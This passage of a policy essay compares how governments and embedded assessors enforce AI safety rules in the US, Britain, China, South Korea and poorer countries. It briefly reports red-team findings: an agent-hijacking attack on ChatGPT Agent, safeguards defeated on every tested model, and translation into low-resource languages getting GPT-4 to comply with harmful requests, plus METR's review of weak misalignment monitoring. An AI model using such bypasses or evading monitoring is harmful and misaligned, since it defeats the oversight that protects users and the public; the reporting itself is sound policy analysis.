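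One clear advantage of placing the office inside a financial regulator is that state financial regulators already exchange confidential files about the firms they supervise. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using their existing platform for AI safety reports. A state with no AI staff could then learn of an incident from New York, a modest form of reliance. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, and other states may want the reports without passing their own law.

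### What state officials say about staff

Outsiders usually have to infer a shortage of state capacity from delays and a lack of enforcement cases. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state government. Five spoke before the council's AI roadmap came out in July 2026, and four afterwards. They also read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states.

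Limited capacity was a recurring explanation in the interviews. One member said the people carrying out the plans were overwhelmed, and that the council had paced some commitments to match the staff available. The same member used funding to distinguish a plan from a working rule: "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

North Carolina's documents fit this account. The state requires its agencies to list the AI systems they use and to notify people whom a system may affect, but the policy states that it gives nobody an enforceable right. The roadmap's proposals for handling complaints remain advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues argue that an existing office can keep an inventory as part of its routine work, whereas a complaints process needs new staff and legal standing. The state has therefore adopted the duties that are easiest to administer.

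The members had reason to prefer this explanation, since a staff shortage is less embarrassing than a lack of interest. Gaikwad and colleagues accept that symbolism, growth politics and industry influence may also have played a part. Legal authority mattered too, because the governor could order agencies to make lists but only the legislature could create a right to sue. A bill that would require developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours has been stuck in committee since March 2025. The study is also about a state's own use of AI, and an agency that struggles to keep track of its own software is far from able to examine another organization's model.

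Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, sorted 385 US state AI bills by the wealth, age and politics of the states that introduced them. Rich, Democratic-leaning states introduced the most bills, and inactive states were typically either poor or politically opposed to regulation. They conclude that money enables a state to regulate AI, while political will determines whether it does. Their data cover bills, not enforcement. California and New York are both rich and Democratic, so comparing them with the rest of the country cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of will.

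### The federal government

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety, and President Trump has tried to stop the states from filling the gap. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to challenge state laws deemed to impede American leadership in AI, and threatening to withhold infrastructure funds from states that did not comply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already opened an inquiry into overriding state laws, which California's attorney general opposes (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

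An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force, but the order can make it more expensive to enforce. A state that fines a developer may now have to defend its law against the federal government as well as the company. One of the North Carolina council members cited the risk of a federal challenge as a difficulty for any AI statute. A poor state that depends on federal money has more reason to back down than California does.

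The federal government's technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first full budget year, a small fraction of what a developer spends to train one model. CAISI cannot demand access to models or impose fines, and it tests models by agreement with their developers.

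Such agreements can produce useful results. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known trick for hijacking agents, the flaws let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company wanted to know about the flaws and could easily fix them, so a fine would have added little. The arrangement would have faced a harder test if CAISI had found that the product should not go on sale.

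In December 2026 another federal agency tried to influence developers without a rule. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *New York Times* broke the story, which Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

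The NSA employs many mathematicians, so it is one of the few agencies able to judge a developer's findings itself. It has little authority over developers, and its influence comes from contracts, security clearances and the chance that Congress will act if the companies refuse. It has used such influence before. In the early 1980s, after a quarrel with the agency, many academic cryptographers agreed to send it their papers for review before publication.

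The companies seem to have agreed to the part of the request that also suited them, since a leak would damage their reputations, and refused the part that could have lost them their lead. The pressure still brought some result within days, whereas a fine under the AI Act would take years. But nobody outside can check what the agency asked for or why, and the NSA has its own interest in learning of weaknesses that others don't know about. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that the companies should disclose their findings carefully and keep working, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. A formal rule would have given her a procedure for making that argument.

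### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has much more technical capacity than CAISI but also lacks enforcement powers. The government founded it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. That year it had a budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. The EU's unit for frontier models had 36 people when its powers took effect. Britain hired faster partly because it could pay salaries above normal civil-service rates and did not have to spread jobs among 27 nationalities.

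By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, says that its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, though the effort required had risen sharply. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A regulator could use such evidence to check a company's claims about its safeguards, but the institute, as a research body, can only pass its results to the company and publish general findings.

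The British institute also depends on companies for access to their models. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. But Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, according to *TIME*, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its pledge. Google disputed this, and it faced no penalty because the pledge was not legally binding. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still has no statutory power to compel them to provide access.

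Britain does have regulators that can punish the same companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. But the officials who know how to test AI for severe risks cannot fine anyone. Combining their expertise with the power to fine would take an act of Parliament and little new spending, which suggests that the obstacle is political. Ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and some ministers may also believe that developers share more with a friendly institute than they would with a regulator.

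Voluntary access has some merit, because companies that expect a fine are likely to send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. But the institute's record suggests that companies grant access most reliably when they gain from the test and have time for it. They have the most reason to refuse in the cases that matter most for safety, such as a rushed release or an alarming result.

### China

China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, polices online content, and the country's AI rules grew out of that work. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file the results with the regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346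 generative services had done so.

The assessment follows a technical standard issued in 2024, which lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of forbidden content such as incitement to subvert the state, along with discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Schäfer recommended this kind of precise rule for officials with limited expertise, and a provincial office can apply it.

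Officials also run tests of their own. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they questioned companies' models in batches, and an employee of one company in Hangzhou recalled a team of officials doing the audit in its conference room. The company failed at first and spent months adjusting its model. Few other governments have examined commercial models in this way before allowing their release. The government publishes little about how many officials do this work, but the regulator has branches in every province and can call on the police and the app stores.

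The same officials run enforcement campaigns. One that began in April 2025 targeted the misuse of AI, including unregistered services and tools for swapping faces or cloning voices. After its first phase, the regulator reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of over 960,000 items of content. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The campaign totals measure activity, not compliance, and a regulator that announces its own results has an incentive to inflate them. Even so, no Western AI regulator approaches this level of enforcement.

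China regulates severe risks much more lightly. Under the 2024 standard, providers should pay attention to long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but the standard includes no test for them. A national safety framework revised in September 2025 covers loss of control at greater length but is voluntary. The safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 are also voluntary, made to themselves and to one another.

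The content tests are also a poor template for dangers such as help with making a pathogen. A model that refuses 95% of 500 forbidden questions may still answer 25 of them. The regulator can accept that rate for insults to officials and delete them later, but even one full set of instructions for making a pathogen may be too many. The rules on generative AI also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that tests a model internally, or releases it for download abroad, faces none of these checks.

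China therefore has the administrative and coercive capacity to make AI companies comply, and it uses most of that capacity to enforce the government's priorities for speech. The officials who sat in that conference room could ask about pathogens if their superiors told them to. They would need different expertise to judge the answers, but China already has a practice of inspection, a registration system and the power to block a launch. The state's priorities limit its enforcement on severe risks much more than its capacity does. Enforcement is fast partly because companies have no independent court in which to resist it, so a foreign government could not simply copy the system.

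### South Korea

South Korea became one of the first countries to apply a general AI law when its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage the risks of systems used in fields such as health care and hiring, and to take safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computation. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. It can investigate companies and order them to correct or stop violations.

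South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and regulators have promised a grace period of at least a year before they impose any, according to the Cyprus Mail's summary of an analysis by the research firm Omdia. The same maximum applies to a company that disobeys an order to stop. By Becker's reasoning, even if the ministry hired enough engineers to detect every breach, a $20,000 fine would deter only violations worth less than that, and a frontier developer that compared only the costs would ignore any duty that was more expensive to meet.

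South Korea's government granted the grace period because it wants the country to become a leading AI power and its companies complained that the rules were unclear and would burden start-ups. The period also gives firms time to learn the rules and the ministry time to hire. Most companies prefer to obey a known law, and Korean officials can put pressure on domestic firms through licences, contracts and publicity. Those methods work less well on a foreign developer with a small Korean office.

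South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024 inside a public research laboratory, supplies some technical capacity. It planned for a staff of about 30, which would be a respectable number in a country with only a few developers of large models. Its staff have had little to enforce so far.

South Korea's privacy regulator has shown that the state can move quickly when an agency has a clear objection and controls access to customers. In February 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission found problems with how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek handled Korean users' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country at the regulator's request and restored them in late April after changing its practices. The ministry enforcing the AI Basic Act belongs to the same civil service and has a stricter-sounding statute, but it has much less to threaten a company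 with.

### Assessors inside the companies

Private evaluators have begun to do part of the work where governments lack engineers or the right to send them into AI companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

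OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, the safety laboratory Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In the same week, Bonta accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with redacted emails and blog posts. OpenAI was thus letting assessors it had chosen look inside the company while resisting a state that had the legal right to ask for information.

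METR's work shows what such access can contribute. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm and, to a much smaller extent, because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

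An official could not have reached that last conclusion from the published report alone. METR's verdict also shows that an assessor who depends on a company's goodwill does not always flatter it. But readers have to take METR's word for the most important evidence. A regulator would need the withheld examples to act on the review, and it has no automatic right to them.

Unlike METR, which is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank. The bank cannot send them home, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. Even with these legal rights, resident examiners can grow too close to the bank they watch. After an outside review in 2013 raised this worry, the main American supervisor of national banks decided to rotate its examiners more and reconsider keeping them in the banks' offices.

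An assessor who depends on consent faces a dilemma even if nobody bribes or threatens it. It gains from publishing a harsh finding only if

value of publishing now > chance of losing access × value of future access

Suppose an assessor values a harsh finding at 1 for its benefit to the public, and its own future access at 10. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that publishing will lead the company to end the arrangement, the expected loss is 0.5 and it should publish. At 15%, the expected loss is 1.5, and softening the finding begins to look responsible. The dilemma is hardest for conscientious assessors, because they value future access the most. METR published its criticism, so it either thought the risk was small or accepted it. Nobody can know how METR, or a smaller organisation with fewer alternatives, would respond after a company had ended an agreement.

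METR has relied on donations instead of fees from the companies it evaluates, so payment is less of a problem than it was for the Gujarat auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. But developers still choose their assessors, and OpenAI decides the scope of the work. The developers that volunteer are also unlikely to be the ones that most need watching. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. A company with weaker monitoring than Anthropic's can avoid a critical review by not inviting an assessor.

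There are also few assessors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and competes with governments and developers for the same engineers. A state that relied on these organisations would be using capacity that others already use, and would have to pay for more of it.

Legislators could reduce assessors' dependence on developers by having the regulator assign them, as the Gujarat trial suggests. The law could also let the regulator read the report before any redaction, and forbid a developer from ending the arrangement without the regulator's consent. California could try these measures before most governments because it has subpoena powers and a new AI programme. Bonta could already ask for unredacted versions of any reports OpenAI's assessors produce, though he might have to sue for those too.

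## Countries with few regulatory staff

Many poorer countries have few lawyers who can sue an AI developer, as California's can, and few engineers who can test its models, as Britain's can. Most also have no binding AI law, so there are hardly any enforcement cases to count. The evidence comes instead from people who have worked in or with these governments, from interviews, and from indices that rate each country's readiness for AI.

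### Offices promised and opened

In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) draw on a decade in Bangladesh's civil service. In early 2026 Bangladesh released an AI policy that proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with some of a court's powers. The country's income per head is about $2,800, and its main government databases cannot exchange data. Chowdhury and Das expect the new bodies to start with officials on loan from other ministries. One body, a data governance authority, would probably start with a dozen people, most with no machine learning experience.

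That is a forecast, but it comes from people who know how such offices fill their posts, which policy documents rarely explain. It also shows the problem with spreading scarce staff across seven bodies, since at least four would have no good engineers if the government could hire only three.

Chowdhury and Das describe similar gaps in three other countries, two of which have since moved:

| Country | Promised body | Latest position |
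|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Responsible AI Office, later planned as an authority | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| Indonesia | AI Ethics Council, in a 2020 strategy | Did not exist in April 2026 |
| Rwanda | Responsible AI Office, in a 2023 policy | Cabinet approved a National AI Agency in June 2026 |

Ghana first produced its AI strategy in 2023, but its president launched it only on 24 April 2026, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs Clean Business Data First*. Business & Financial Times' *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026) reported that in July the government promised a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones.

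Rwanda has raised more money for AI than Chowdhury and Das suggest. They write that its policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and that the government had raised $1.2 million by 2023. The $1.2 million figure dates from the policy's launch, when The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported that at least that much was "already funded or budgeted". In 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $7.5 million to a Rwandan centre for developing AI tools, according to Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *TechHub Chronicles* (2025). The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* put the centre's total funding at roughly $17 million. If all of it counts towards the plan, Rwanda has raised about a quarter of the total. But the centre's money pays for tools in health, farming and education, not for inspectors.

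Accounts differ on whether Rwanda's AI office has opened. *The National AI Policy* (2023), from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommended opening it inside the ministry within a year to coordinate the plan and promote responsible AI. In June 2024 a ministry technologist told The New Times that the ministry had established an AI office, but Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that it had yet to open. Both accounts could be true if the ministry had named a few of its staff as the AI office without giving them a budget.

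The mandate of Rwanda's new National AI Agency includes AI ethics and safety, alongside investment, skills and commercialisation, but the country still has no binding AI law for the agency to apply. President Paul Kagame appointed three of its senior officials on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy* reported that the Cabinet had left the agency's staffing and funding to later regulations. In allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), the law student leader Moses Mugisha writes that the agency can bring companies together and guide strategy, but that its power to compel them is unclear.

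### What lawyers and auditors report

Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked Nigerian lawyers whether their institutions could govern AI. They posted an online form to a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had qualified between 2005 and 2007, and 27 answered between February and June 2024. In December they held a discussion with seven more lawyers from finance, insurance and other companies.

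The lawyers described regulators who did not understand AI systems and foreign rules that nobody had adapted to Nigeria. Okoro and colleagues add that Nigeria has struggled to enforce its environmental, cybersecurity and intellectual property laws. They suggest that agencies may lack the will, the resources or the technical knowledge, but the lawyers' answers are not enough to rank these reasons. The lawyers' reports about their own employers are more reliable. One worked for a multinational that had taken its AI policy unchanged from its parent company, and another for a financial technology firm that relied heavily on AI but had no AI policy.

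Only 7% of the group replied to the survey, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply. Nobody interviewed a regulator. The survey also closed just before two large enforcement actions. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million, partly over its handling of Nigerians' data, and in August the data protection agency fined a large bank several hundred thousand dollars. Nigerian agencies can evidently punish companies, including foreign ones, when documents are enough to prove the breach, but neither case required anyone to test an AI model.

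In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia over ten years. Latin American governments alone have used or planned at least 234 algorithms.

One of their audits shows how this lack of scrutiny can hide a model's errors. A Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk and suggested alerts for the top 5%. Its developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the model predicted whether a child would be removed from the family, which happened to only about three children in 1,000. It flagged 50 children in every 1,000 and caught 73% of the removals, so only about two of the 50 would be removed. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions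 that had commissioned it never released it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint", but they mean the capacity to use AI well. For example, a landslide warning in Rwanda saves lives only if officials can get it to the village and move people out. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of audits to a lack of funding instead. Every review that their organisation, Eticas, carried out in these regions happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to fund it. Brazil's national plan sets aside $4.25 billion for AI but less than 0.5% of that, about $21 million, for oversight.

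Eticas has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells audits and wants funders to require them, but its record supports part of the claim. Small teams assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region on modest budgets and found fixable problems in each. The developers had all agreed to these reviews, however. The reviews show that poor countries can get systems examined cheaply, but examining the system of a company that refused would require a regulator with the power to compel it.

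### What readiness indices measure

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition scored 188 governments on 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A published AI strategy earns points, so Ghana could have raised its score by launching its strategy, even if it never opened the office.

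The AGILE Index, led by a research group in Beijing, deals more directly with regulation. Its 2025 edition scored 40 countries on their level of AI development, general conditions for governing AI, laws and other instruments, and effectiveness of governance. The last category covers matters such as public understanding of AI and openness of data rather than enforcement.

Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index as evidence that middle-income countries trail rich ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to put regulation into practice. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in resources, but the index cannot show how much enforcement differs. If an index gave 20 points each for having a strategy, a law, an agency, research centres and computing power, a country with all five would score 40 points more than a country with three, even if neither had ever inspected a company.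 A low score is more informative than a high one, because a government without engineers cannot test a model, while a government with engineers may choose not to.

The indices of AI readiness also disagree with one another. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven of them that found average correlations of only 33–47%. The two general indices of state capacity have a correlation of 0.91. If the 33–47% figures are ordinary correlation coefficients, researchers agree much more about which states are capable than about which are ready for AI.

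Albayaydh and Flechais studied a similar problem in cybersecurity, where assessors score countries mostly through workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups. A government can earn credit for an awareness campaign even if no one heard it. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, yet a domestic worker whose employer films her with a smart camera may not know of any authority she can complain to. Donors use these scores to direct hundreds of millions of dollars, so governments have a financial reason to do what earns credit from assessors.

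In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) score the policies of seven countries and the EU on what the documents provide, including whether the responsible institutions could carry out the policies. They state that the result does not estimate enforcement success. Measuring enforcement would require counts of inspections, complaints resolved and products changed, which few governments collect for AI.

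### Structure, will or imitation

Chowdhury and Das say that the gap between policy and enforcement is structural, not a matter of political will. Rwanda's shortage of specialists supports their view. In *Rwanda* (allAfrica, June 2026), an opinion piece, Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. He found two people, both busy for the whole year, and a regulator would be competing for them too.

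Ghana, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda all have medicines regulators that WHO rates at maturity level 3 for at least some products. Rwanda created its agency only in 2018, so governments at this level of income can build a technically competent regulator within a decade. For medicines, they had a detailed WHO standard, outside assessors and large buyers that cared about the result, and this kind of help does not exist for AI. These governments cannot fix their lack of capacity to enforce AI safety rules this year, but it need not be permanent.

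Money alone does not explain the gap either. If Rwanda hired 20 people to supervise AI at $40,000 each, a high salary there, they would cost $800,000 a year, about 5% of the average yearly cost of its AI plan. Finding 20 people would be hard, but a government that wanted them could start with five and train the rest.

Ghana's customs service gives stronger evidence that priorities matter. In February 2026 it began using an AI system at Tema port to check whether importers were understating the value of their goods. Customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). Importers could not find out how the system had valued their goods, and every dispute went to an office in Accra that met twice a week. In April freight companies called a strike over the lack of a working appeals process. The state had found the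 capacity to install the software, and it could also supply the clerks, customs experts and extra meetings that an appeals office needs, without hiring machine-learning engineers.

A third explanation is that governments copy rules written for richer states. Development scholars had described this pattern long before AI. Chowdhury and Das think Bangladesh's policy reads as if it had been written in Brussels. They also note that Germany's development agency and UNESCO helped Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh, and that Google put $2.1 million into Nigeria's strategy. Copying can explain why a policy proposes seven bodies in a country that could barely staff one. It explains less about Nigeria, whose strategy leaves nothing to enforce because it places no binding duties on anyone.

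Rwanda offers a partial test of whether imitation is the main obstacle to enforcement, because it avoided the worst of the copying. Its policy focused mainly on skills and concentrated on five sectors: health care, banking and digital payments, online commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture. Ministers chose to train people before writing binding rules. Rwanda has attracted money, and the share of its people online rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024. But like its peers, it has no enforceable AI duties, which suggests that imitation is not the main obstacle.

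Rwanda chose those sectors because it wanted to encourage AI in them. Its plan assigned many offices to promote the technology but none to stop a harmful product. Promoting AI first was reasonable for a country with few engineers, but it means the lack of enforcement is partly a choice. One country's experience cannot show which explanation matters most elsewhere, but it suggests that fitting a policy to local needs and finding some of the money will not produce enforcement unless someone is responsible for it.

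The same five sectors could be a basis for regulation. Rwanda's medicines agency could examine AI diagnostic tools, and its central bank could examine software that decides who gets a loan. Both already license the companies involved, and the power to withdraw a licence is a strong form of coercive capacity.

### Acting on the firms that use AI

Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries build the most advanced AI models, and other countries mostly use them. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call these other countries deployer states and argue that they can still enforce AI rules by applying them to local firms that deploy the models.

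Proponents of regulating firms that use AI argue that these firms have staff, assets and customers in the country, so officials can punish them without help from a foreign government. The firms are also numerous and fairly small, which makes it harder for them to capture a regulator or hire away all its experts. Those that obey the rules will want the regulator to act against competitors that do not, and may report or sue those competitors. They will also want safer models from their suppliers, since they would otherwise share the blame for failures.

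Suppose a bank in Accra uses an American model to judge loan applications. The central bank can send the bank 200 pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex or home region, and count how often the two decisions in a pair differ. If they often do, it can order the bank to stop using the model. Officials need patience and some knowledge of statistics for this, but they don't need direct access to the model or contact with its developer.

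The argument assumes a competitive market, which small countries often lack. Safaricom handles most of Kenya's mobile payments. A regulator would find it much harder to stop a service that nearly every household uses. The state is also often the most important user of AI, as in Ghana's ports. In such cases an AI regulator would have to act against the finance ministry, so a more independent body, such as a court or an auditor-general, might do better.

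Openly downloadable models make supervision easier in some respects and harder in others. A bank that runs one on its own computers can give officials an exact copy, and no foreign company can suddenly change the model. But anyone else can download it too, including fraudsters who clone voices and people who make sexual images of classmates. These users are not licensed firms and will not register, so the state has to rely on ordinary criminal law and on police who can trace them. No government can recall a downloaded model that turns out to help with making weapons.

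Foreign providers that serve the public directly are another gap in enforcement. A student in Kigali who asks a foreign chatbot for medical advice deals with the developer directly, with no local firm in between. Rwanda's 2023 policy includes registering foreign cloud providers and auditing their compliance, which would at least tell officials whom to contact. But a company without an office or assets in the country can ignore those officials, and it may lose little by leaving.

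A government with few technical staff can still make local internet companies block a service, even if it can't judge whether it should. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked the chatbot Grok after it produced sexual images of real people, and restored access about three weeks later when its owner promised safeguards. Indonesia still had no AI Ethics Council, but the harm was obvious, the government had control over the networks, and the population was large enough to matter to the company. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021, and Twitter agreed to register locally and pay taxes. But the block followed Twitter's deletion of a post by Nigeria's president, and a West African regional court later ruled the block unlawful.

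Hacker and colleagues accept that firms using AI cannot control every risk and that few states can enforce rules abroad. They propose that deployer states act together in the bodies that write international technical standards, where each national member usually has one vote. This would cost less than suing a developer, but a vote is of little use to a country that cannot send someone able to follow the discussion.

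A deployer state can manage much of the everyday harm with modest resources. It needs a list of the AI systems used in a few important sectors, a place where people can complain, sector regulators willing to use their existing licensing powers, and a small central team to help them with technical questions. These measures would not protect it from the severe risks of the most capable models. It would have to leave those risks to others or rely on others' work to examine them.

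### Borrowing someone else's evaluation

Medicines regulators can rely on WHO's assessments, but no equivalent body evaluates AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and private assessors such as METR have the expertise, but they can examine models only on terms that developers accept. The European Commission can demand documents from developers, but it would need a legal basis to share trade secrets with Ghana. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only Kenya and Singapore as Global South members of the international network of AI safety institutes, and they note that these institutes do not monitor systems already in use.

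Persuading AI developers to take part would be harder than choosing an assessor. Drug makers cooperate with WHO because regulators and large buyers require an assessment, while AI companies can already sell almost everywhere without one.

Donors could change that incentive. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership to bring AI to health, education and other programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that such projects may depend on one company's model and on tests that company designed. Donors could fund only models that have been independently evaluated, and require developers to share the full report with regulators in the countries concerned. This would do for AI roughly what UNICEF's purchasing rules do for vaccines. It would also give donors a great deal of power over governments that had no part in choosing the tests.

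How far a regulator can rely on a foreign evaluation depends on the risk. A model that can help a skilled person make a pathogen in London can also do so in Kigali, because that person can write in English. One good assessment of that risk could serve every country. Test results for safeguards are less likely to hold across languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time, against less than 1% in English. Newer models probably do better, but a regulator cannot assume so for its own language without testing.

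Differences between populations matter even for AI tools that do not process language. Suppose a tool for reading chest X-rays catches 90% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. In a clinic where one patient in ten has tuberculosis, two-thirds of the people it flags have the disease. In a general screening programme where one person in 200 has it, only 8% do. A foreign report could state both rates correctly and still mislead a ministry about how many healthy people would be sent for treatment.

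A small state can do this local part of the testing itself. If fluent speakers checked 500 answers from a health chatbot and found 10% wrong, the true error rate would probably be within about three percentage points of that. At five minutes an answer, the checking would take one person about a week. Nurses and farm advisers who speak Kinyarwanda are much easier to find than people who can retrain a model, but someone still has to write good questions and decide how many wrong answers are too many.

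The regulator must also know that the model in use is the one the assessors tested. For a downloaded model, officials can detect any change by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it without telling anyone, so the borrowed report may describe a model no longer in use. The state would need to require the provider or the local firm to announce changes, and it would need staff to repeat the 500 questions after each announcement.
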